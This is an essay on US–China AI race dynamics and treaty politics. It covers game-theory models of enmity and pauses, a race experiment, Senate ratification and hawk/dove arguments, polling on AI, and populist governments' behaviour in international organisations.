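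Armstrong and colleagues' model gives every team the same enmity. But the inequality that limits the leader's safety describes the follower's choice, so if the teams' enmity differs, the follower's matters. While the US is ahead, American hatred of China does no harm by itself in this model, but it does if it convinces Chinese leaders that an American victory would be a catastrophe for them. Brundage and Werner's proposal to reassure Beijing would target China's enmity directly, while Bannon's quarantine would probably increase it.

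Fear of AI also affects enmity, which is what a country would lose from a rival's victory divided by what it would lose from a disaster. If Chinese leaders came to think a disaster would be twice as bad, their enmity would halve even if they trusted Washington no more than before. With a lead of 0.3, a fall in enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would allow full safety. A nationalist such as Bannon pushes enmity down by warning about superintelligence and up by warning about China.

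A law that requires safety differs from one that limits capability. Suppose the leading country credibly ordered its companies to take complete precautions. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but their payoffs imply that a follower 0.1 behind would reduce its safety to just under 0.9 and overtake. The risk of disaster would be about 10 percent, against 80 percent in the ordinary race at enmity 0.5. At that level of enmity, the leading country values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, so it would expect about 0.45 from losing under the law and at most 0.2 from the ordinary race. At enmity 1 it would get nothing from the rival's victory and would rather race. Two Americans who agree about every risk in the model could therefore disagree about a unilateral safety law because one of them fears a Chinese victory more.

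Countries can also lower enmity without liking each other better. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology or merging into joint projects, which Hawley's decoupling bill would forbid. Bova and colleagues studied firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the firms consider profits going to the chosen causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity of 0.8 then has the effect of only 0.5, and the average risk for two firms falls from 59 to 42 percent. A treaty that guaranteed the loser a share of the benefits could work the same way, but a nationalist government would have to promise part of its winnings to the rival.

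### How people behave when they fall behind

The model assumes that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more right away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead when the race ended won a large prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

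Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither held up. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, players who were level with their opponent and had chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Being ahead seemed to make players more careful. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That second result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The title's claim that falling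 behind "drives" unsafe development is stronger than this evidence supports.

The finding that players copy an unsafe opponent is firmer, and it gives some reason to worry about claims, true or not, that a rival country is cutting corners. But the experiment provides little evidence about enmity. Fernández Domingos and Han did not vary how players felt about each other, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins everyone.

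### Races in which time helps

The table's row for equal limits shows a weakness of the 2013 model. In the model, extra time does not make AI any safer, so nothing improves when both countries slow down equally. But most people who want a pause want it to give safety research time to catch up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the follower is six months behind the leader and advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up, and safety research continues during that time. The numbers are illustrative and come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if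 both pause for 12 months.

This is a much better result for acting alone than the earlier model gives, but it assumes that the danger from both countries ends once either one finishes. A 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7 percent risk if that assumption holds and a 79 percent risk if each country carries on to the end even after the other has finished.

The effect of a domestic limit also depends on when it slows development. One rule in Gan's model slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Ignoring the follower, this lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But if the follower is racing, the rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race and the follower can catch up when both have their most dangerous systems. A pause at the start avoids this.

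Gan's results also give some support to nationalists who want to keep American research from China. If the follower picks up the leader's ideas at half the rate, it takes almost three months longer to catch up. If the leader uses that extra time to pause for longer, global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. But Hawley's bill includes no such pause, and Gan leaves out the cost of the restrictions.

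A joint pause gives each country a reason to cheat, so the two have to pay for monitoring. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 12 months at the beginning of the pause but less than six after two years. As the warning gets shorter, the countries need more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

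Hostility affects this calculation through the value each country places on being in control. Gan sets it at 4, compared with 1 for survival alone, so losing control to a rival is four-fifths as bad for a country as a catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8 in the 2013 model. Gan had no evidence for these values, but trying others in the same formulas shows the direction of the effect. The agreement would last until about month 12 if both countries valued control at 6, and until about month 30 if they valued it at 3. Valuing control somewhat is still useful, because the threat of restarting a program deters cheating, and a country that cared too little about control would not restart its program after catching its rival cheating.

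### Distrust and alarm

Hostility also changes what countries believe about each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competitors who would each stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may never stop. When trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. With moderate trust they might either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust an endless race becomes very unlikely. Dodge and Hochberg describe a China that always cheats, which is close to the competitor that never stops. If American leaders believed that description, China's willingness to stop might not be enough for a deal.

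Better monitoring does not always solve this problem. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make stopping less likely, because each competitor would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which competitors can slow down and speed up again. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder in this model, because a competitor that cheats can build a longer lead before the other responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's strength can be harmful, but in their model each side chooses its precautions only once. Such knowledge helps when each side can respond to the other over time.

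The same model gives a reason public alarm might help. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the two economists study. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint can. Fudenberg and Koh wrote both papers about firms but think the results might apply to the US and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute. Hostility is part of what they call the winner's advantage. The smaller that advantage, the less terrible a catastrophe has to seem before both countries prefer to pause. When the countries are nearly level and fear each other more than they fear AI, both race.

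They also find that under some conditions the leader pauses out of fear and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A backlash confined to the US could produce this outcome, because it would raise fear of catastrophe in only one of the two countries.

### Companies inside countries

All of these models treat each competitor as a single player, but a country can contain several competing companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much of the danger could come from rivalry inside one country. In its model, three companies race for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. They finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend development to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. Because the model has no foreign rival, a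 nationalist movement that forced such a rule on the companies could remove most of the danger while remaining hostile to China.

A foreign rival makes the domestic rule harder to keep. In Gan's two-country model, if the leader developed AI at that slow pace, the follower would overtake it in about 14 months. For the rule to last, the country would need an agreement with the rival or a less drastic slowdown.

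Breaking up AI companies, a common populist demand, could make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though each expects to be worse off for it.

Enmity is also difficult to measure. A survey can record how many Americans dislike China, but enmity is how bad someone considers a rival's safe victory compared with a disaster, and few people have a settled view of either. A general, a chief executive and a factory worker in the same country might give very different answers. Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, which would describe leaders who prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

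### If the rival's victory really would be worse

A nationalist can accept the mathematics and reply that high enmity is correct. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful," in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If he is right about the dominance, advice to be friendlier is irrelevant, because a trailing country with enmity of 1 gains nothing from the leader's safe victory and has no reason to allow it.

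Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that premise and argue that it is a reason not to race. If superintelligence could cancel out a nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack American data centers before the US finished building it. A system able to defeat a great power's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race gives them less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept control, whoever ran the system would have enormous power at home, which should trouble nationalists who already regard the AI companies as oligarchs.

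Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, a way to verify restraint could be enough to prevent the race.

The argument against racing is strongest against people who expect a sudden and decisive advantage. Much of it doesn't apply to someone who expects gradual gains, but that person also has less reason to race, since a country that fell behind would have time to recover. The argument is also weaker against a government that is confident it can control its own AI and hide or defend its data centers. And countries in a trust dilemma will still race if neither trusts the other.

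Much therefore depends on whether China is already racing to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it does not yet appear bent on doing so. If they are right, an American program designed to defeat China could give Chinese leaders a reason to start.

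## Can nationalist leaders win consent for agreements that others cannot?

Even if two governments were each willing to stop racing if the other did, each would still have to convince its own skeptics that the other would stop. When Sanders urged Trump to do with Xi what Reagan did with Gorbachev, he was relying on an old idea that leaders known for opposing a rival can more easily persuade skeptics to accept a deal with it. Richard Nixon built his early career on fighting communism, so when he went to Beijing in 1972, few Americans suspected him of being soft on Mao. Political scientists have argued ever since about whether it takes a leader with a hawkish record to make such an overture.

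### Why a hawk's signature carries more weight

A hawk is a leader known for distrusting a rival state, and a dove is one known for conciliation. Most legislators and voters cannot tell whether a deal with a rival is safe, so they look at who proposes it. A dove might propose a deal even if the rival were likely to cheat, but a hawk would not, so a hawk's support is evidence that the rival will comply. A hawk also faces less opposition from the right, because most people there who dislike such deals are the hawk's own supporters.

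Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China would keep an AI agreement, and the president has intelligence that settles the question. The president will certainly propose the agreement if China would comply, and will propose it with probability r if China would cheat. Once the president proposes it, the senator should put the chance of compliance at

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r) = 1 / (1 + r).

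If a hawk would never sign a deal that China would break, r is 0 and the senator's estimate rises to 100 percent. For a dove who would sign whether or not China would break the deal, r is 1 and the estimate stays at 50 percent, even though both presidents may be offering the same text.

History is a poor test of this idea because doves may attempt reconciliation only when they expect to succeed. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) instead used survey experiments that varied a leader's reputation while keeping the situation the same. It found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin reconciling with an enemy.

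A deal also needs the other country's consent, and a hawk's offer may look less sincere to that country. In two experiments in the spring of 2021, nearly 4,600 Americans read about a fictional Russian leader, either a hawk or a dove, who closed one of Russia's Arctic bases. They then said whether the US should close some of its own. When the US was the stronger power in the Arctic, about 30 percent wanted to reciprocate if the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46 percent if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger, fewer than 20 percent wanted to reciprocate in either case. Support rose to 44 percent only when Russia gave up its advantage by closing seven of its nine bases.

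If Chinese officials react as those Americans did, they will be more suspicious of an offer if it comes from a hawkish American president. China is also behind in advanced AI, so its leaders may reject any modest offer that leaves them behind. They might respond to a large concession, such as an end to the chip restrictions, but American nationalists would find that concession the hardest to forgive.

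### The price of a dove's treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, accept that hawks have an advantage but deny that doves are helpless. In their model of arms control, each country spends a share of its resources on its military. An American who cares about the contest with the rival to degree g values military spending of m, against the rival's n, at

(1 − m) + g · m / (m + n).

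A leader's payoff has two parts. The first is the resources left for everything else, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing for, multiplied by a weight, g. Hawks have a higher g. If both countries spend a quarter of their resources on the competition, a leader with a g of 1 is content with that level. A leader with a g of 0.64 would rather spend 15 percent, even if the rival cut nothing. A treaty gives such a dove political cover for cuts he wanted anyway, so senators can't infer much from his signature.

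A hawk who signs an agreement is believable because he would regret the deal if the rival cheated. By contrast, Sanders's bill would pause American AI development whether or not China joined, so if he were president and signed a treaty, senators would learn little about whether China would comply. The same would be true of a nationalist who wanted the AI companies stopped no matter what, however harshly he spoke about Beijing.

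Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can seek an endorsement from a senator who specializes in defense, is more hawkish than the senator whose vote decides the outcome, and knows as much as the president about the rival. The specialist endorses the treaty in return for a concession on another issue, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement is still informative when everyone knows about the concession, because a hawkish specialist would demand a larger one to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one. Kreps and colleagues write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could have gone to China too, but "his ticket would have been more expensive." They call the extra concessions a dove must make the ratification premium.

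### What presidents paid

Nixon's arms agreements with the Soviet Union, known as SALT I, passed the Senate in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" this anyway. Jimmy Carter had to concede much more to win support for SALT II. Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom other senators followed on defense, asked for real increases in military spending of 4 to 5 percent when Carter had requested 3. Carter held out for months, then agreed to about 4 percent in December 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and he withdrew the treaty. Kreps and colleagues think he had come close to getting it through the Senate. A crisis over Taiwan could similarly mean that an AI agreement would require more concessions than any president would make.

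Ronald Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate both countries' ground-launched medium-range missiles. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and 91 percent of the Republicans who voted supported it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a hawk's advantage doesn't fully pass to a successor. Republican administrations negotiated it, and George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, but Bill Clinton had to get it through the Senate. Jesse Helms, the conservative chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted the independent arms control agency folded into the State Department. Clinton agreed, and Helms let the convention reach a vote, then voted against it along with 25 other Republicans. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Two years later, the Senate rejected Clinton's treaty to ban nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48,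 with only 7 percent of voting Republicans in favor.

The closest comparison in *The Ratification Premium* is between two treaties with Russia that had similar terms. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty passed with no votes against it, although John Kerry complained that it was flimsy and barely provided for verification. Barack Obama's New START treaty passed in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. By then Obama had promised $85 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear weapons, more than he wanted to spend.

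Obama's reputation probably explains part of the difference, but other things had also changed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, New START created a new inspection system that senators could criticize, and Republicans had become more eager to deny a Democratic president a victory. Kreps and colleagues point out that this partisan motive has the same effect as hawkishness in their model, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from votes alone. Their study covers only two pairs of treaties, so it makes the premium plausible but is too small to measure it.

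### Hawks who do not want a deal

In the same model, hawkishness helps only up to a point. A president past that point will not make even the smallest cut that the foreign country would accept, so no treaty is possible. Dodge and Hochberg, who reject any AI arms control with China, are past that point. The Nixon argument therefore applies to hawkish leaders who want an agreement, and is no reason to think that a hawkish movement opposed to one will make it easier to reach.

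Trump resembles Nixon in some ways. He has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, so it would be hard to accuse him of wanting to slow AI for its own sake. If he signed a strict agreement with Xi, many Republicans would conclude that the danger was real and the terms were sound. But this argument assumes that a hawk gains nothing from a bad deal. Senators who thought Trump had traded away AI limits for soybean purchases or a good headline would be less persuaded by his signature.

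Hawks outside the administration can also block a deal or demand concessions for their support. Senator Henry Jackson accepted SALT I in 1972 after Nixon backed his demand for equal limits in the next agreement. When Carter concluded that agreement, SALT II, Jackson compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties, but he opposed SALT II while planning to run for president in 1980. Obama's officials contacted Senator Jon Kyl at least thirty times about New START and offered him much of the money he wanted for nuclear weapons. He withdrew his support anyway, and they had to turn to another Republican, Bob Corker.

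Someone like Josh Hawley could play Corker's part in an AI treaty. Senators who worry about China would take his endorsement seriously, because he has tried to cut nearly every tie between American and Chinese AI. In return, he would probably want tighter limits on chips and research. Those would be harder to grant than the extra defense spending that Carter and Obama offered hawks. Moscow does not seem to have objected to that spending, but a chip embargo would directly target China just after it had signed the treaty. A president could instead offer money for military AI. That might satisfy both Hawley and Beijing, but it would build up the kind of system that the treaty was supposed to make less dangerous.

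Kreps and colleagues also warn that their argument may not apply to other subjects. Few interest groups lobby on arms control, so a president can settle matters with a handful of specialists. On trade, many groups lobby and inform Congress, so the president has more people to win over and less of an information advantage over them. AI resembles trade, because rich companies have a lot to lose from limits on training. Voters also follow AI more closely than they followed New START, which 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about just before the Senate voted on it. An AI treaty would come after a midterm campaign in which data centers were a prominent issue, so senators would have to explain their votes to people who already have opinions about AI.

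### Counting to 67

The November 2026 midterms changed where the 67 Senate votes for an AI treaty could come from. Democrats took nine seats from Republicans, the last of them in Alaska. They will hold 56 seats from January 2027, according to *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026). That total includes two independents who caucus with Democrats, according to *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026).

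If all 56 Democrats supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 of the 44 Republicans, or one in four. In the outgoing Senate it would have needed 20 of 53, or nearly two in five. The table applies the share of Republicans who voted for each earlier treaty to both Senates, counting every Democrat as a yes vote.

| Treaty | Actual vote | Republicans in favor | Total in the outgoing Senate | Total in the new Senate |
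|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-range missiles, 1988 | 93–5 | 91% | 95 | 96 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 74–26 | 53% | 75 | 79 |
| New START, 2010 | 71–26 | 32% | 64 | 70 |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 48–51 | 7% | 51 | 59 |

The midterms made the biggest difference to a treaty like New START, which a minority of Republicans would support after hard bargaining. Such a treaty would have fallen three votes short in the outgoing Senate but would pass in the new one with three votes to spare. A treaty as unpopular with Republicans as the test ban would still fail by a wide margin.

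It is optimistic to assume that Democrats would vote together. Some of the new senators come from conservative states such as Texas, Kansas and Mississippi, and the Alaskan winner, Mary Peltola, ran as an independent-minded moderate. Democrats might also hesitate to give Trump a triumph before the 2028 election. For each Democrat who voted no, one more Republican would have to vote yes.

The Senate can only vote on a treaty that a president has chosen to negotiate. Trump is president until January 2029, so until then the Democratic gains in the midterms matter only if he wants a treaty. Even then they would make little difference, because he could probably win the votes of far more than 11 Republicans. The gains would matter more to a Democratic successor, who would need to win over one or two Republicans like Corker and several of their colleagues.

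### Agreements without two-thirds

Presidents can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, a deal with another government that does not go to the Senate as a treaty. Nixon did this with the part of SALT I that limited offensive missiles. He sent it to both chambers for ordinary votes, and it passed the House by 329 to 7. An AI agreement made this way would need a House majority and the usual 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 Democratic votes, it would need four Republicans, compared with 11 for a treaty.

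A president needs no vote to set up a hotline, order government laboratories to share test results, promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons, or loosen or tighten chip exports under existing law. But he probably couldn't fine a company for training too large a model, or make it admit Chinese inspectors, unless Congress passed a law. Kreps and colleagues note that even agreements that avoid formal ratification may need legislative majorities to carry out their terms. A compute agreement or a halt to superintelligence would therefore almost certainly involve Congress.

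Executive agreements are also easier for the next president to abandon, and foreign governments know this. Trump has taken the US out of the Paris climate agreement twice. But ratification offers only limited protection, since he also left Reagan's missile treaty in 2019, three decades after 93 senators had voted for it. A two-thirds vote does show a foreign partner that both parties accepted the deal, so the next election is less likely to undo it.

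### What voters want

Voters would accept senators' support for an AI agreement but would not be enthusiastic about it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they favored safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

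Putting safety ahead of innovation had by far the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. They preferred international rules to national ones by only about three points, and that preference came from the five countries that do not lead in AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

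Americans' lack of preference suggests that a president could choose either route without offending most voters. But the proposals did not name any partner country, and Americans who have nothing against "international" rules in general may still object to rules agreed with China. The proposals also did not cover loss of control over advanced systems, where the case for acting together is strongest. The Chinese result is even weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign, since Chinese citizens don't vote on treaties and may give pollsters answers close to the official line.

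Another survey suggests that fear of AI does not always lead people to want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from advice to commanders to weapons that kill without human approval. Hawkish respondents were more supportive of military AI, but so were people who saw AI as riskier, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers suggest that some people may see AI's dangers as a reason for their own country to have it. A campaign that frightened voters about AI without offering them an agreement could therefore increase support for an arms race.

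Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in all nine countries. A pledge to keep humans in control of lethal force may therefore be the limit on military AI that governments could most easily win public support for.

Recent American polls show that the parties largely agree about AI and disagree about China. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans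 want to slow AI development but not stop it, which favors a compute agreement over a permanent ban.

Americans are more divided over competition with China. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and that Trump's voters in particular prioritized staying ahead. But the question was about one country slowing down alone. A treaty that also slowed China would remove much of the objection, at least for people who believed China would comply.

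On relations with China in general, a Brookings Institution survey found in December that Democrats favored cooperation while Republicans wanted to preserve the American advantage, though both wanted to avoid war (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*). The Republican position may be softening. Kafura (2026) reported for the Chicago Council in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, now support cooperation and engagement with China.

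None of these polls included a question about support for an AI treaty with China, so any estimate of its popularity among Americans by party is a guess based on related questions. We can also learn little from them about nationalists, because party and hawkishness are both poor proxies for nationalism. A person can distrust China without objecting to international bodies, for example. The closest measure is a question in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey about whether countries should work together on global problems even if that means giving up some national sovereignty. People who agreed favored international rules on AI more strongly, while left-right position made no difference. This is consistent with the idea that attitudes to sovereignty matter more here than ordinary ideology, but the question doesn't distinguish people who dislike foreign powers from people who dislike international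 organizations.

### Do voters follow their leaders?

Voters may change loosely held opinions when a leader acts. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested this with the Paris Agreement and described the results in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). In early January 2025, before Trump's second inauguration, they told some Americans that experts expected the US to leave the agreement. Others read that it would probably stay, or that the outcome was uncertain. People who expected withdrawal supported the agreement less, especially Republicans. After Trump announced the withdrawal on January 20, they questioned some of the same people again and found that Republican support had fallen by 9.3 percentage points.

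The drop after the announcement has no comparison group, so other events in those weeks may have contributed to it, but it is consistent with the experiment. Americans' beliefs about climate change itself hardly changed, which suggests Trump's supporters changed their minds about the agreement more than about the problem. In Argentina, telling people that their country might leave the agreement reduced support for it, while telling them that the US had left made no meaningful difference.

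The study covers leaders who leave agreements, so we can only infer that supporters would also follow a leader into one. On AI, many Republicans seem open to persuasion. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's job performance, but 42 percent were unsure what they thought of his AI policy.

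## What do populist governments do inside international institutions?

Trump's voters became less supportive of the Paris Agreement when he left it, but leaving is among the rarest things populist governments do to international institutions. Most populist leaders stay in the bodies they denounce, and some work closely with them out of public view. If they treated an AI agreement the same way, the main danger would be poor compliance by governments that were still formally part of it.

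There are several reasons to expect populists to cooperate less than other leaders. They distrust foreign officials and experts, so a warning or endorsement from an international body does little to persuade them, and a rebuke from one can even help them politically at home. They dislike handing decisions to people the nation did not elect. They also suspect that the domestic elite will keep the gains from any agreement, and those who are also nationalists worry that foreigners will get too much. An AI treaty could raise all of these objections. It would rely on the judgment of an international group of scientists and admit foreign inspectors, and critics could say that it shielded the largest companies from competition or let China catch up.

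### Who leaves, and why

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses news reports and archives to count 387 voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The rate has not risen recently, and neither populism nor nationalism systematically predicts which countries leave. Nationalist governments are far more common than withdrawals, so most such governments must stay.

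Countries usually leave an international organization, or threaten to, because they want it to change and have failed to change it from inside. The countries most likely to leave are those whose policies have diverged from other members' and those whose power is declining, since their threats will have less influence later. A rising country can wait and bargain from a stronger position. Governments carry out only about one threat in ten, and about half of the countries that leave come back. The US left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave a third time on December 31, 2026.

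Nationalist governments in Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations in the 1930s. But the next cluster of exits from international bodies, from 1949 to 1952, came mainly from the Soviet Union and other communist states in Eastern Europe, which quit the World Health Organization (WHO) and several other bodies as the Cold War set in. This suggests that a worsening rivalry between the US and China could threaten an AI agreement more than populist dislike of international bodies would.

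Nationalism may still matter more than these results imply. Electing nationalists can itself move a country away from the other members, and an analysis that holds this distance constant would miss part of nationalism's effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that organizations with tough enforcement do not lose members more often, but the governments that most dislike enforcement may never have joined those organizations. The finding therefore may not mean that a treaty with inspectors would keep its members.

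On January 7, 2026, Trump announced that the US would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the list was less drastic than it looked. The US belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and only a handful of them, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, were on the list. About half of the 66 were UN bodies, a few of which have no member states, so the US had no membership to withdraw. One of these, the UN University, published their analysis. Trump did not withdraw the US from the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, or from the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

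The list was more severe than the number of organizations suggests, because it also included the UN climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement rests. Pasquettaz, in *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism*, presents Trump as an exception among populists because he acts on his threats. Giorgia Meloni, by contrast, attacked the European Union while in opposition but spoke of partnership with it once she was Italy's prime minister. Pasquettaz goes too far in concluding that Trump rejects multilateral cooperation altogether, since he kept some of it. Still, a record that ends in 2022 is a poor guide to his second term.

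Trump might tolerate an AI agreement that resembles the international bodies he kept. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give the US a veto on its Executive Council, like the one it has on the Security Council. A body in which every country had one vote would look more like those he left. Pasquettaz notes that populist governments tend to cut the foreign aid they give through international organizations while keeping or increasing what they give directly to other countries. They may likewise find a deal between two governments easier to defend at home than a worldwide one.

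If the US left an AI agreement, other countries might follow. Britain left the UN's industrial development organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, though they may have had the same complaints as Britain rather than been copying it.

### Ways to disengage without leaving

*Beyond Exit* (Pacciardi, Spandler and Söderbaum, 2024) compared Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary with the first Trump administration. Both often criticized and obstructed international institutions and extorted concessions from them, but they rarely left. The table uses definitions from *Populism, Sanctions and Sovereignty* (Tuna, 2025), which draws them from that study. The last column is hypothetical.

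| Form | What the government does | Example | Under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Publicly attacks the institution's work, structure or values | Orbán called IMF loans a "muzzle" | Calls the inspectors agents of a globalist plot |
| Obstruction | Blocks decisions, breaks obligations or stays away from meetings | Trump blocked the appointment of judges at the World Trade Organization | Delays inspectors' visas or vetoes the budget |
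| Extortion | Demands changes under threat of withholding money or cooperation | Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018 and won lower costs for the US | Threatens to leave unless the limit on training rises |
| Exit | Ends its membership | The US left UNESCO in 2018 | Withdraws and resumes development |

Exit is the rarest form because a government that leaves gives up money, influence and a foreign opponent to denounce, all of which it keeps by staying. Legislators or voters may also object to leaving, and the other members may offer concessions to prevent it. Orbán quarreled with the European Union for sixteen years, and Hungary was still a member when he lost the April 2026 election (The Nation, 2026).

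Leaving becomes more attractive when membership brings little except censure. The Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British colonies, suspended Zimbabwe in 2002 over election malpractice and political repression. Robert Mugabe rejected compromises from South Africa, Nigeria and Jamaica, and withdrew Zimbabwe the following year. Tuna also warns that milder forms of disengagement can do lasting damage. Repeated threats wear down trust among members, and if several governments obstruct an institution for long enough, it may stop working.

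Obstruction could be more dangerous than exit in an AI agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a state to announce its withdrawal a year ahead, which would warn the other members. They would get no such warning from a government that stayed in and delayed inspectors at the border. The US or China could also veto the Executive Council's decisions without breaking any rule.

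### Cooperation in private

Populists also cooperate more than their speeches suggest. Carnegie, Clark and Kaya (2024), in *Private Participation*, looked for this cooperation in the archives of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Before a meeting, each country's representative on the IMF's board can file a written statement explaining the country's position. The IMF keeps these statements secret for three to five years, so a leader can argue a case there without voters knowing at the time.

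*How Hostile Actors Cooperate with International Organizations*, a research summary in The Journal of Politics, reports that countries with populist leaders filed about 80 percent more statements than other countries, after adjustment for other differences. The researchers collected about 55,000 statements from 1987 to 2017. A computer analysis of the wording found that populists' statements were just as positive as other countries', so populists weren't simply filing them to complain. But they were less likely than other governments to take part in the IMF's loan programs, which are public and often unpopular.

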